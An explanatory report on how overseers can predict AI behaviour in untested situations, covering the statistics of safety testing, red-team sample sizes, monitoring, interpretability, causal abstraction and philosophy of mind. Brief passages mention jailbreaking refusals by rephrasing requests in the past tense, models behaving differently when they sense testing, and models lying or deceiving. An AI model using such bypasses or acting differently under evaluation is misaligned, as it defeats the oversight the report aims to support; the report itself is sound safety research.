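# Predicting how AI systems will behave in new situations from high-level descriptions

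## What has to be predicted, and why oversight depends on it

Predicting the behaviour of an AI system means saying, before the system runs, what it will do when given an input or placed in an environment that nobody has tried. The people responsible for the system need such predictions, including the developer who must decide whether to release it, the company that connects it to company email and accounts, and the regulator. They all have test results, but they lack a way to infer from those results how the system will behave in situations the tests left out. Machine learning papers call such situations "out-of-distribution" because they differ from the training and test data. This report calls them "new situations".

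People constantly predict one another's behaviour in new situations. Someone who knows that a colleague wants a promotion, or that the colleague believes the meeting starts at ten, can predict a fair amount about what the colleague will do in circumstances new to both of them, without knowing anything about the colleague's neurons. Such predictions rely on a high-level description, which characterises a system by a few quantities, such as its goals, beliefs, values and traits, or by the rule it follows. The alternative is to describe what each unit inside a network does. So far, descriptions of individual units have yielded few predictions about new situations, and how much better high-level descriptions do is an open question.

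### Two tasks for an overseer

An overseer has two jobs that are easily confused. The first is to predict what the system will do in a given situation, such as when a customer threatens to sue or when the system comes across a database it has permission to delete. The second is to start from a harm and look for the situation that would bring it about.

Skill at predicting a system's behavior does not guarantee skill at finding dangerous inputs, or vice versa. If a system does something harmful on one input in 100,000, a forecaster who always predicts good behavior is right 99.999% of the time but never finds a dangerous input. An attacker who tries a thousand phrasings until one gets the system to give instructions for a poison has found a dangerous input, but may have no idea how the system will respond to the next phrasing.

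In principle, a good enough answer to the first question would also answer the second. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper that sets out a research programme on anticipating where AI systems succeed and fail, notes that anyone with a predictor for single cases can apply it to a large set of cases and pick out the worst, or in favourable conditions calculate the worst case directly. But somebody has to supply the set of cases, and there are too many possible texts to count. The search also tends to turn up the predictor's mistakes, because the inputs for which it forecasts disaster include some that it gets wrong.

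### How a language model is made, and what is inside it

Most of the systems in question are language models, which are neural networks that take in a text and return a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A program picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Because the choice is random, the same question can get different answers on different runs. A setting called the temperature controls how often the program picks less likely tokens.

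Developers make such a model in two stages, pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, they start with random values for the network's parameters, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that set how strongly each unit acts on the next. They feed the network passages from an enormous collection of text and compare its probabilities with the token that actually came next. An algorithm then adjusts every parameter slightly to make that token more probable. After pre-training, the network can continue almost any kind of text in the style of almost any kind of writer. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The developers first train it on examples of good answers. Then the model produces its own answers, which people, other models or automatic checks score, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

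Nobody writes down the rule that a trained network follows. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research on the internal workings of networks, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) stress that developers design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Several rules may fit the training data equally well and lead to different behaviour only in a new situation. If the network then competently pursues a goal other than the intended one, researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

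A neuron is one unit in a network, and its activation is the numerical value it takes on a given input. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons. For example, adding 0.6 times the first neuron's activation, subtracting 0.3 times the second's, and so on through thousands of neurons might give a total that is high whenever the text is in French. Researchers turned to directions because single neurons were hard to interpret. As Sharkey and colleagues recount, one neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things, and a leading hypothesis is that networks represent more properties than they have neurons by giving each property its own direction and using only a few at a time.

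A feature is a direction that researchers have given a meaning, such as "French text". To find features without deciding in advance what to look for, they often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. To build a probe, researchers instead choose a property, label some texts for it, and train a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a successful probe shows only that the information is present; the network may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to intervene on the network. Ablation removes or neutralises a part to see how the behaviour changes. A less disruptive method copies activations from one run into another. For example, if activations recorded on "the capital of Italy is" are copied into a run on "the capital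 of France is" and the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the copied activations carried the information about which country was named. A circuit is a set of parts and connections that together perform a task.

### What a clean test record leaves open

Sharkey and colleagues argue that no finite set of behavioural tests can fully capture what a model does, because some behaviour may appear only in circumstances nobody foresaw. This is almost self-evident, but arithmetic shows how much it matters in practice.

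Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each use, independently of the others. Its chance of passing *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it passes them all, the usual 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance equals 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound is therefore about 0.03%. A system with that failure rate would fail about 30,000 times, on average, in 100 million uses. To reduce that number to ten, the overseer would need about 30 million tests without a failure.

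Statisticians in other fields have dealt with this problem for decades. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a survey of methods in drug safety, reports that regulators require the same rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial, and that the rule can make an unobserved effect look more frequent than it is. The bound is an upper limit and doesn't show how far below it the true rate lies. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that if the rate were higher than the bound, a clean record would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring. This is a weaker claim than a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.03%. Assigning a probability to the rate itself requires a prior, that is, some grounds for confidence from before the tests.

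Self-driving cars show how much testing is needed without such grounds. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on a RAND Corporation study, a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to demonstrate a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles with 95% confidence. The figure comes from setting the earlier 3/*n* equal to that rate and solving for *n*. The study itself, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, concluded that existing fleets would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive the necessary miles, so test-driving alone could not establish safety. In older kinds of engineering, much of the confidence that testing could not supply came from knowledge of the design. Zhao and colleagues observe that machine learning rules out most of the established ways of getting that confidence.

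Ordinary testing is enough for frequent failures, but an overseer needs something else for rare and serious ones. Kaur (2026) calculates how many tests are needed in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. With 458 clean results, the odds shift by a factor of ten from a harm rate of about 1% of prompts towards a rate half as high, and several public test sets are about that large. For a harm that occurs once in 10,000 prompts, the same shift takes 46,049 clean results. A system with that failure rate passes all of 10,000 tests more than a third of the time, yet would fail about 10,000 times in 100 million uses.

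Even these figures overstate how much the tests show, because they assume independent trials. Test writers commonly produce families of prompts by varying a template, and a model tends to respond similarly to prompts in the same family. The standard correction divides *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average family size and ρ is the correlation within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. Ten thousand tests then count for roughly 2,900 independent ones, and the allowance over 100 million uses rises from 30,000 failures to about 100,000. Kaur treats this correction as rough, but clustering always raises the allowance.

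One safe response to a prompt does not show that a model will always respond safely, even to that same prompt. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports taking 100 samples for each configuration of prompt and settings. The failure rate was about 5.5% even at temperature zero, where the program always takes the most likely token and one would expect repeating a prompt to make no difference. The count also depends on what the tester calls a failure, so an overseer has to choose a definition before predicting it. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the measured failure rate by the expected number of queries, as above, under three definitions: harmful answers only; harmful answers and any other failure to refuse; and both of these together with gibberish.

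### "New" is a matter of degree

All of this holds only if real use resembles the tests. Kaur argues this without statistics, using the example of a model that fails on only one kind of input, which is vanishingly rare in the tests but makes up nearly all of real use. The model will show no failures in testing and then fail almost every time people use it. Without some assumption that links the tests to use, a clean test record sets no upper limit on how often a system will fail in use.

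Kaur compared two public test sets of harmful requests with 9,089 queries that real users had put to chatbots. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the test prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. A measure based on meaning gave nearly the same gap, so the test sets do not represent ordinary use. They may still be close to what attackers send, as their designers intended, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

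Novelty is a matter of degree. Running the same prompt again is hardly new. A different prompt from the same source is a little newer, and a translation is newer still. Giving a model control of a bank account when it has only ever answered questions is a much larger change. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) distinguish two problems that can arise between testing and deployment. The first is a change in the kind of query, and the second is an increase in the number of queries. An evaluation typically uses hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day, so even an unchanged mixture of queries will produce cases that the tests never reached.

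Whether a situation is new in the sense that matters depends on what the system responds to, so textual similarity alone cannot settle it. Attackers have got past a model's refusals by putting a harmful request into the past tense, which changes almost nothing for a human reader. Presumably a model also handles some requests that look very different in exactly the same way. The overseer does not know what the system responds to. It might, for example, respond to signs that it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. If a high-level description of the system is correct, the overseer can use it to tell which differences between situations matter and which can be ignored.

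*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives an imaginary example of six self-driving cars that each succeed on 62.5% of their journeys. The first fails on winding roads, the second fails in fog, the next two fail depending on some combination of bends and fog, and the last two fail in no visible pattern. Average performance does not distinguish the six cars, but a passenger who knows the first car's pattern can predict whether it will fail on a road it has never driven by checking a map for bends.

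### Why not simply watch the system?

An alternative to prediction is monitoring, which means reading the system's inputs, activations or outputs while it runs and raising an alarm when something looks wrong. Sharkey and colleagues consider prediction harder than monitoring but also more desirable. It is harder because a monitor can observe the actual case, so crude correlations can be enough. For example, a signal that fires both when a model recognises deception in a text and when the model is about to deceive will give false alarms, but it will catch the deception.

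Prediction is more valuable because developers decide whether to release a system, and customers decide whether to give it access to their accounts, before they can watch it work. Some systems also act through tools, and an alarm raised after such a system has sent a payment or deleted a backup comes too late. Prediction can also prevent wasted work. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment in which a small predictor estimated the chance that GPT-3, a 2020 language model, would succeed at each data-formatting job before it attempted the job. Rejecting jobs with a predicted chance of success below 1% avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers.

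Monitoring has an advantage over prediction because it deals with real use and doesn't require guessing what that use will be like. But a monitor is itself a classifier that somebody built and tested on a finite number of examples, so relying on it still requires predicting whether it will fire in a new situation.

Sharkey and colleagues go further and call accurate prediction in new scenarios "arguably impossible" without an understanding of the model's internals. They hope that researchers will one day be able to list all the mechanisms in a network and show that none would produce a given harm, though they say the strong form of this needs substantial progress in methods. No number of tests could support such a claim, because it covers every situation. But the limits of testing establish only that prediction needs some account that extends beyond the tested cases, and an account of the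 model's goals does that as much as an account of its neurons. Sharkey and colleagues themselves expect that knowing a system's values or goals would improve predictions across a broad range of contexts. Experiments are needed to determine whether learning them requires studying the network's internals.

### How to score a prediction

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* offers a definition that applies to every kind of account. What it proposes to predict is the validity of the outcome, meaning any measurable property that the overseer cares about, such as correctness or safety. Nobody has to foresee the exact words of an answer. The unpredictability Q of a system in use is then the lowest average loss that any available predictor can achieve:

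Q = min E S( p̂(V | H), v ), with the minimum over all p̂ in F_b

H is the history up to the moment of prediction, which includes the situation, the system, the user and what happened earlier. p̂(V | H) is the set of probabilities that the predictor assigns to the possible outcomes, v is the outcome that occurs, and S is a penalty for the distance between those probabilities and v. F_b is the family of predictors possible with a budget b of data and computing power. Predictability therefore depends on who is predicting and with what resources, and a system that looks erratic today may become predictable when somebody finds the right quantity to measure.

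For S the paper recommends a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster does best on average by stating the true probabilities. The most common is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no event is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, but the best possible average can be above zero. For example, a forecaster who knows that a coin lands heads 70% of the time can do no better than an average of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 per toss.

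A prediction score means little without a baseline. In one of the paper's examples, the task was to predict whether artificial agents would succeed at navigation problems in a competition. Forecasting success every time gave a Brier score of 0.453 (lower is better). Using the overall success rate as the forecast gave 0.248, and using each agent's own success rate gave 0.176. A statistical model that used every available fact about the task reached 0.148, and one that used only the agent and the reward's size, distance and vertical position reached 0.154. Those four features predicted almost as well as the full set, which is encouraging for high-level descriptions. But most of the improvement over the first forecast came from base rates, so reporting 0.154 by itself would overstate what the model added.

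A fair test of a description therefore requires the forecaster to commit to a prediction before the system runs, because once the response is known, "it wants to be helpful" can explain a refusal as easily as a compliant answer. The test situations must not have been used to develop the description. The forecasts should be calibrated probabilities, so that outcomes given a 20% chance happen about a fifth of the time. They must also beat simple alternatives, such as predicting the base rate. Another alternative is to copy whatever the system did in the most similar situation already tested, and a description that doesn't improve on this adds nothing to the existing test results.

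Jones and colleagues come close to this standard. They had models generate large numbers of queries meant to elicit instructions for dangerous substances, and measured how likely each query was to succeed. From at most 1,000 of these queries, they forecast the highest success rate among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then checked the forecast against the measured rate. Their forecasts were off by 1.7 powers of ten on average, compared with 2.4 for a simpler statistical baseline. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. However, the small and large samples came from the same source, so the study tested forecasts for larger numbers of queries but not for different kinds of queries.

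An average score can be very misleading when failures are rare. If a system fails on 0.03% of inputs, always predicting "no failure" gives a Brier score of 0.0003, which is nearly perfect, but it doesn't help find the failures. Methods for finding dangerous situations should instead be judged by how many they find and how many false alarms and wasted trials they produce, compared with trying inputs at random.

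## Theoretical arguments about the right level of description

Philosophers and cognitive scientists were debating levels of description long before language models existed. We can describe a person as a collection of cells or as someone who wants lunch, and both descriptions are true. The debate was about which description to use for prediction, and what makes the more abstract one true.

### Three stances towards a chess program

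In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three strategies, which he called stances, for predicting what a system will do. His example was a chess-playing computer.

A forecaster who takes the physical stance works out the machine's next state from its present physical state and the laws of physics. In principle this always works, but nobody could trace the currents through a computer during even one move. The design stance relies on knowing what the parts are for. Someone with the code might know that the program looks six moves ahead (counting both players' moves), scores each resulting position by the pieces left on the board, and picks the best line. That person could work out the move without knowing any electronics, but with about 30 legal moves in each position, they would still have 30⁶, or roughly 730 million, lines to score.

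Someone taking the intentional stance treats the chess program as an agent that wants to win, knows the rules and can see the board, then predicts that it will do what such an agent would do. If the opponent leaves a queen undefended, the program will probably take it. If only one legal move avoids checkmate, the program will play that move. These predictions take seconds to make, but they are less specific, because they cannot single out one move in a quiet position with ten reasonable ones.

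The stances that take less work to apply depend on assumptions. The design stance assumes that the machine works as its makers intended, and the intentional stance assumes that the program is good at achieving its goals. A program that looks only six moves ahead will fall into a trap that closes on the eighth, and only someone who knows about the limit can predict this. This matters to an overseer searching for dangerous situations, because those are often the situations in which such an assumption fails.

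The design stance is mostly unavailable for a trained network because nobody designed its mechanisms. The overseer has a complete numerical description of the network and can always try the intentional stance, but has little between those two levels. Much of the work by researchers who study the insides of networks is an attempt to develop descriptions at that intermediate level.

### Real patterns

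*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) argues that describing what a program "wants" can be more than a manner of speaking, because a pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data shorter than a list of every item. Dennett used pictures of regular bars under varying amounts of random noise. A simpler example is a row of 1,000 dots that alternate between black and white, except for ten errors. Listing the dots takes 1,000 bits. Stating the rule takes a few bits and locating each error takes about ten, so the short description needs little more than 100. If half the dots are wrong, at random, no description is shorter than the list and there is no pattern left. Using a pattern between these extremes means accepting some errors in return for brevity.

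Dennett's other example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. Everything that happens follows from this rule, but people who watch the grid soon start talking about "gliders", groups of five cells that shift one square diagonally every four ticks. To predict where a glider will be after 4,000 ticks, they count 1,000 squares along the diagonal instead of updating every cell. This forecast holds only if the glider doesn't run into anything.

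Dennett considers beliefs and desires to be patterns of this kind. He thinks they have exceptions but are real because they support predictions that would take more work to make any other way.

### Marr's three levels

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, proposed a different set of levels in his book *Vision* (1982). His levels are questions that a full explanation has to answer, whereas Dennett's stances are ways of predicting. A 2024 paper by He, Achterberg and colleagues recommends Marr's scheme to AI researchers and illustrates it with a cash register. The computational level describes what the register does, which is add. The algorithmic level describes how it represents numbers and what steps it follows, such as adding decimal digits from the right and carrying. The implementation level describes what it is physically made of, such as gears or silicon.

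A customer who knows only that a cash register adds can predict the total for a basket of goods that nobody has ever bought together. But the customer would need to know about the lower levels to predict what the register will do when the total has more digits than it can hold. So the computational level is enough for most new situations, and it fails at limits that aren't part of its description.

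He and colleagues apply the levels to deception by language models. At the computational level they ask, among other things, which aspects of a model's input and internal state determine whether it will lie. At the algorithmic level they ask how the model represents the truth and the intention to deceive, and at the implementation level they ask which parts of the network carry those representations. They think research on networks has concentrated on implementation and left the computational level relatively unexplored. However, an overseer who wants to predict whether a model will lie needs an answer to the computational question.

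### Attitudes as well as concepts

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) argues that a high-level description of an AI system should include its propositional attitudes, such as beliefs, desires and intentions. These are attitudes toward a proposition, which is something that can be true or false, such as that it is hot outside. Chalmers contrasts this approach with conceptual interpretability, which identifies only which concepts are active.

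Knowing which concepts are active in a system is not enough to predict its behavior. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition is not enough either, because a system that represents an earthquake may believe that one has happened or may have one as its goal.

Chalmers aims for a "thought log", a running record of a system's attitudes. In his example, a chess program has the goal of winning, judges with a credence (degree of belief) of 0.8 that moving its queen to f8 will win, adopts the goal of making that move, and makes it. A reader of this log can predict that the program would presumably have looked for another winning move if the opponent had guarded f8. The reader couldn't predict this from a list of active concepts ("queen", "f8", "winning").

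Filling in a log requires principles for inferring a network's attitudes from its state, and Chalmers describes two families of them. Information principles hold that a state represents whatever it correlates with, which is roughly what a probe measures. Use principles assign attitudes based on what the state leads the system to do. On a use principle, a system wants an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true. Behaviour alone therefore constrains beliefs and desires only in combination. A chess program that leaves its queen undefended may be offering a sacrifice or may have missed the threat, and these explanations imply different play in the next game.

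Chalmers acknowledges that no broad and reliable technique for thought logging exists. He thinks sparse autoencoders suit concepts better than propositions, since no list of features could include one for every proposition. He also sees no clear sign that these autoencoders capture attitudes such as goals.

### Causal abstraction: testing whether a network follows a rule

The most developed test of whether a network follows a high-level rule comes from the theory of causal abstraction. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain this test with a network that takes three numbers *x*, *y* and *z* and outputs their sum.

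The researchers first write down a high-level model. In this example, they hypothesize that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third, so the model has variables *S* = *x* + *y* and *w* = *z*, and its output is *S* + *w*. They then propose a map from the network's states to these variables. One possible map treats the activations at one location, L₁, as encoding *S* and those at another, L₂, as encoding *w*, and ignores the remaining details.

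They test the map by copying activations from one run into another, as in the earlier example of Paris and Rome, and call this swap an interchange intervention. They run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record the activations at L₁. Then they run it on (1, 2, 3), which would normally give 6, but overwrite L₁ with the recorded activations. If L₁ encodes the first sum, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. An output of 9 would suggest that L₁ carries only *x*, since 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, while 15 would suggest that it already carries the total of all three numbers. An output of 6 would mean the swap had no effect.

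Let C(a; S ← a′) be the high-level model's output on input a when *S* takes the value it has on input a′, and let N(a; L₁ ← a′) be the network's output after the corresponding swap. The hypothesis about L₁ is then

C(a; S ← a′) = N(a; L₁ ← a′) for all a and a′

with a matching condition for L₂. If the inputs are single digits, there are 1,000 of them and a million ordered pairs, so a computer can check every case. When all of them pass, anyone can reason with the three-line model in place of the network.

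In larger networks, researchers test a sample of pairs and report the share that pass. According to *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), perfect scores are rare in complex networks, but the higher the score, the more justified researchers are in reasoning about the high-level model instead of the network.

### How a map can pass every test and then fail

The definition in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) requires the match to hold for every input and every intervention. A test on a sample shows only that it holds for the cases tested, and the adding network makes it easy to see how much weaker that result is.

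Suppose the researchers test only the numbers 0 to 4. That gives 125 inputs and 15,625 pairs, and the map for L₁ passes on every pair. But the network stores only the last digit of *x* + *y* at L₁. The tests miss this because *x* + *y* never exceeds 8, so it always equals its last digit. Given 7, 8 and 3, the high-level model predicts 18, but the network outputs 5 + 3 = 8. If the numbers can be any single digits, the high-level model is wrong on 450 of the 1,000 possible inputs.

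Trained networks show a related problem even within the range of the tests. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, until it added three numbers between 1 and 10 perfectly. The swaps detected the three numbers separately through layer 4 of 12, and only their total by layer 11. In the layers between, no informative hypothesis fitted exactly. The hypothesis that the network adds *x* and *y* first, then *z*, fitted better than the other two orders, probably because GPT-2 processes *y* without access to *z*, which comes later in the input. Pîslar and colleagues conclude that a layer holds different quantities for different inputs, so they combine several simple models and use the input to determine which one applies. Such a combination becomes less accurate as it covers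 more inputs.

A high score can also come from the map itself. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that under fairly weak assumptions a sufficiently complicated map can match any network to any algorithm. They demonstrated this on language models with random parameters, which had learned nothing. The models could not complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name, yet the swap test gave a score of 100% because the map was doing the computation. Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps, which amounts to assuming that networks encode information in directions. Sutter and colleagues also found that a map fitted on sentences with some names failed on sentences with other names.

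Given that failure, a stricter test would be to fit the map on some inputs and score it on inputs of a different kind. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) likewise argue in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that the question of which maps to allow is best studied in connection with generalisation and prediction. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) proposes a method for finding the inputs on which a high-level model holds. The method sorts a sample of inputs into groups within which swaps give nearly consistent results, then trains a classifier to sort new inputs. An overseer could use the classifier to decide when to trust the high-level model, but the classifier also learns from a sample and may misjudge an input unlike any in it.

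### Why a list of parts is not a forecast

An overseer who had a correct label for every feature in a network would know what each feature responds to, but would also need to know how the features act together to predict the network's behavior. In an example from Geiger and colleagues' paper on computational explanation, one unit is active when the first of two numbers is larger and another when the second is larger. The network's output depends on whether the numbers are equal, which can't be determined from either unit alone because the numbers are equal only if both units are at zero.

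The same difficulty arises in language: if "Greg", "Maria", "Italy" and "Norway" are all active in a network, a list of them doesn't show who lives where. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues (2024), who, to read off that Greg lives in Italy, needed a separate probe for how the network links names to countries.

The network's parameters contain all the rules of combination, but using them directly means running the network, which gives an answer for one input at a time. Similarly, researchers mapped every neuron and connection in the worm *C. elegans*, but He and colleagues report that the map was not enough to describe how the nervous system produces the worm's behaviour.

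Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also distinguish a model from a system. The model is the network alone, while the system includes the software around it, which picks the tokens and may add instructions, call tools or combine several models. They write that "only systems behave", so an account of the network alone can miss what matters.

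For example, a network might give a certain bad answer 2% of the time. If the surrounding program draws 50 answers and keeps the one that an automatic scorer rates highest, the bad answer will appear among the 50 in 64% of cases (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). If the scorer rates the bad answer above the others, the system will give it most of the time, even though the network hasn't changed.

An agent's behaviour also depends on its environment. Its tenth step depends on what a web page or a colleague's reply contained at the ninth, which studying the network can't reveal. Errors also accumulate. If a forecaster predicts each action correctly 99% of the time, independently, the chance of predicting all 200 actions in a run correctly is about 13%. Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect groups of agents to behave in ways that analysing each agent separately may not explain, as with a flock of birds or a market.

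A description of the model's goals also leaves out the contents of the web page, but it lets us forecast where the run will end, for example that the model will keep working until the tests pass. That forecast can be right even when most guesses about single steps are wrong.

### Guarantees built from the parts

If researchers could list every mechanism in a network and rule out a given harm, as Sharkey and colleagues hope, they would not need to predict its behavior in individual situations. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who studies the internals of networks, has called this prospect enumerative safety. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which he co-wrote, argues that a network has a finite set of features, so a full list of them would bring researchers closer to showing that it contains no circuit for deliberate deception.

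The argument depends on completeness, because a dangerous mechanism could be in the 1% of a network's computation that a 99% complete list leaves out. The argument also has to cover combinations of features, because a feature for chemistry and a feature for following instructions are each harmless but may together be enough to produce a recipe for poison.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove how accurate small networks are. They studied transformers (the type of network behind language models) with a single layer, trained to output the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. One way to prove the network's accuracy is to run it on every input, which gives the exact figure without requiring any understanding of how the network works.

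Understanding how a network works makes shorter proofs of its accuracy possible. These networks give the most weight to the largest number in the list and copy it to the output. A proof that uses this fact can check how numbers compare with one another instead of going through every list of four. Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies and tried them on 151 networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and they usually gave weaker guarantees, well below the network's true accuracy. More faithful accounts of the mechanism gave tighter bounds.

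Much of the loss came from small irregularities. A trained network follows the tidy algorithm only approximately, and a proof has to add up the worst that each deviation could do, even though most deviations cancel out in a real run. Larger networks have many more deviations, and checking every input is impossible because, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 100-token texts has 470 digits. Also, nobody has written an exact definition of "does not deceive" like the one for "outputs the largest number".

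The short proofs were short because they used both a high-level description, "find the largest number and copy it", and low-level evidence of how closely the network follows it. This suggests that guarantees need both levels.

### Is running the system the only way to know?

*The limited upside of interpretability*, an online essay, argues that studying a network's internals may never give detailed forecasts, however thorough the study. It borrows an argument from the ecologists Beckage and colleagues. Astronomers can calculate the Earth's position millions of years ahead without simulating the years in between. A system is computationally irreducible if no simplified model can skip the intermediate states in this way, so that the only way to learn its future state is to let it go through all of them. Ecosystems often seem to be irreducible, and the essay argues that an advanced AI agent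 in a complex environment plausibly would be too. The most efficient way to learn what the agent will do would then be to run it in that exact environment. The essay gives the Human Brain Project as a warning. The project spent $1.6 billion trying to model a brain from its neurons upwards and, in the essay's view, failed for this reason.

The objection applies mainly to predicting from fine detail. According to the essay, coarse models can work in new situations, as when physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules, though such predictions will probably be limited in scope. Erik, a commenter on the essay, pointed out that nobody can predict the moves of AlphaZero, a chess program far stronger than any human, without running it, yet people who know roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Another commenter, Beth, observed that people are predictable in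 useful ways from their goals, habits and knowledge, and the essay's author agreed. Similarly, the Game of Life can carry out any computation, so no general shortcut gives the fate of every starting pattern, but it is easy to predict exactly what an undisturbed glider will do.

Running the system also has problems. Erik asked how anyone could test whether a model is deceptive without giving it a chance to deceive.

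It is unclear whether the predictable coarse facts are the ones an overseer needs. AlphaZero's victory is predictable because many sequences of moves lead to it and the program adjusts to whatever the opponent does. But whether an agent will delete a backup at some point in a year's work may depend on the wording of one file. If irreducibility holds, forecasts should be fairly good for the outcomes a system steers towards and poor for its accidents.

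### Should anyone speak of beliefs and goals at all?

The philosopher Paul Churchland argued in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981) that everyday talk of beliefs and desires is a theory, and a poor one, because it explains little about sleep, memory, learning or mental illness and has hardly advanced since the ancient Greeks. He expected neuroscience to replace it, as chemists replaced the theory that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston.

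In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) used neural networks to make a new argument for this view, called eliminativism. They described a small network trained to judge sixteen sentences true or false. It stored all sixteen in the same set of connections, so no separate part of it corresponded to the belief that dogs have fur. If minds work like that, they argued, it makes no sense to say that one belief caused an action and another played no part.

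Chalmers grants that "belief" and "desire" are crude terms and that AI systems may need better ones. He proposes "generalised" attitudes that do not require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have a goal of 70. He doubts that anyone will explain people or AI systems without notions close to goals and models of the world. He concedes that describing a system's algorithm will often predict its behaviour better than describing its attitudes, but the algorithmic description may be too complicated for people to follow and may miss generalisations.

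The comparison with phlogiston currently does more to support everyday psychology than Churchland's case against it. Chemists dropped phlogiston when they had a theory that predicted better, and no theory of neurons yet predicts what somebody will do tomorrow better than everyday psychology does. Churchland's argument is stronger against particular assumptions that people carry over from humans to AI systems, such as the assumption that a speaker who sincerely asserts something will still believe it in the next conversation. Chalmers agrees that human psychology may mislead here. He expects AI systems to share only the principle that agents do what they believe will get them what they want, which he takes to be part of what "believe" and "want" mean.

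People who use words like "goal" and "belief" for AI systems disagree about when those words apply. Realists hold that a goal must correspond to something inside the system that causes its behaviour. Instrumentalists hold that it is enough if ascribing the goal yields good predictions. Dennett is closer to the instrumentalists, though he insisted that the patterns these words describe are real. He gave the example of a chess programmer who said that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was true and useful for predicting the program's games, but the program contained no explicit rule to do this, and the tendency came from many parts working together. Anyone who required the belief to appear in the code would have rejected a good prediction.

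A description that merely fits past behaviour gives no reason to expect that it will fit in new situations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly distinguish explanations that refer to real entities from "epistemic" ones, which may supply useful rules of thumb without matching anything in the system. For example, a chess program might be described as trying to win or as trying only to capture pieces. Both descriptions predict nearly the same moves in ordinary games, but they predict different moves when giving up the queen would force checkmate. An overseer cannot tell from a record of ordinary games which description to trust in that position. Finding a quantity inside the program that tracks captured pieces, and showing that swapping in other values changes its choice of move, would favour the second description before any such position arose. This evidence would also come from a sample of positions,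 so it would need checking on positions where the two descriptions disagree.

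## How well people and animals can be predicted without knowing their neurons

For about a century, psychologists have measured how well descriptions of people predict their behavior, and for most of that time they knew almost nothing about the neurons involved. Their results are probably the best guide to what a high-level description can achieve on its own. The accuracy of these predictions depends on whether they concern a single act or a long-run average, and on how much the new situation differs from the old ones.

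### Traits and single acts

A trait is a lasting tendency that people have to different degrees, such as honesty or sociability. In the 1920s Hartshorne and May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal, and found that a child's honesty in one setting did not predict their honesty in another well. Early researchers had expected children who were more honest than their peers in the classroom to be more honest on the playing field too.

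Theodore Newcomb had a similar experience when he studied sociability, as Mischel (2004) recounts in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*. Newcomb kept daily records of how 51 boys at a summer camp behaved in 21 situations, including how much each boy talked at meals and how much time he spent alone. The average correlation between situations was about 0.14, where 1 means that behaviour in one situation predicts behaviour in another perfectly and 0 means that it doesn't help at all. The result shocked Newcomb, and he eventually left the study of personality for social psychology.

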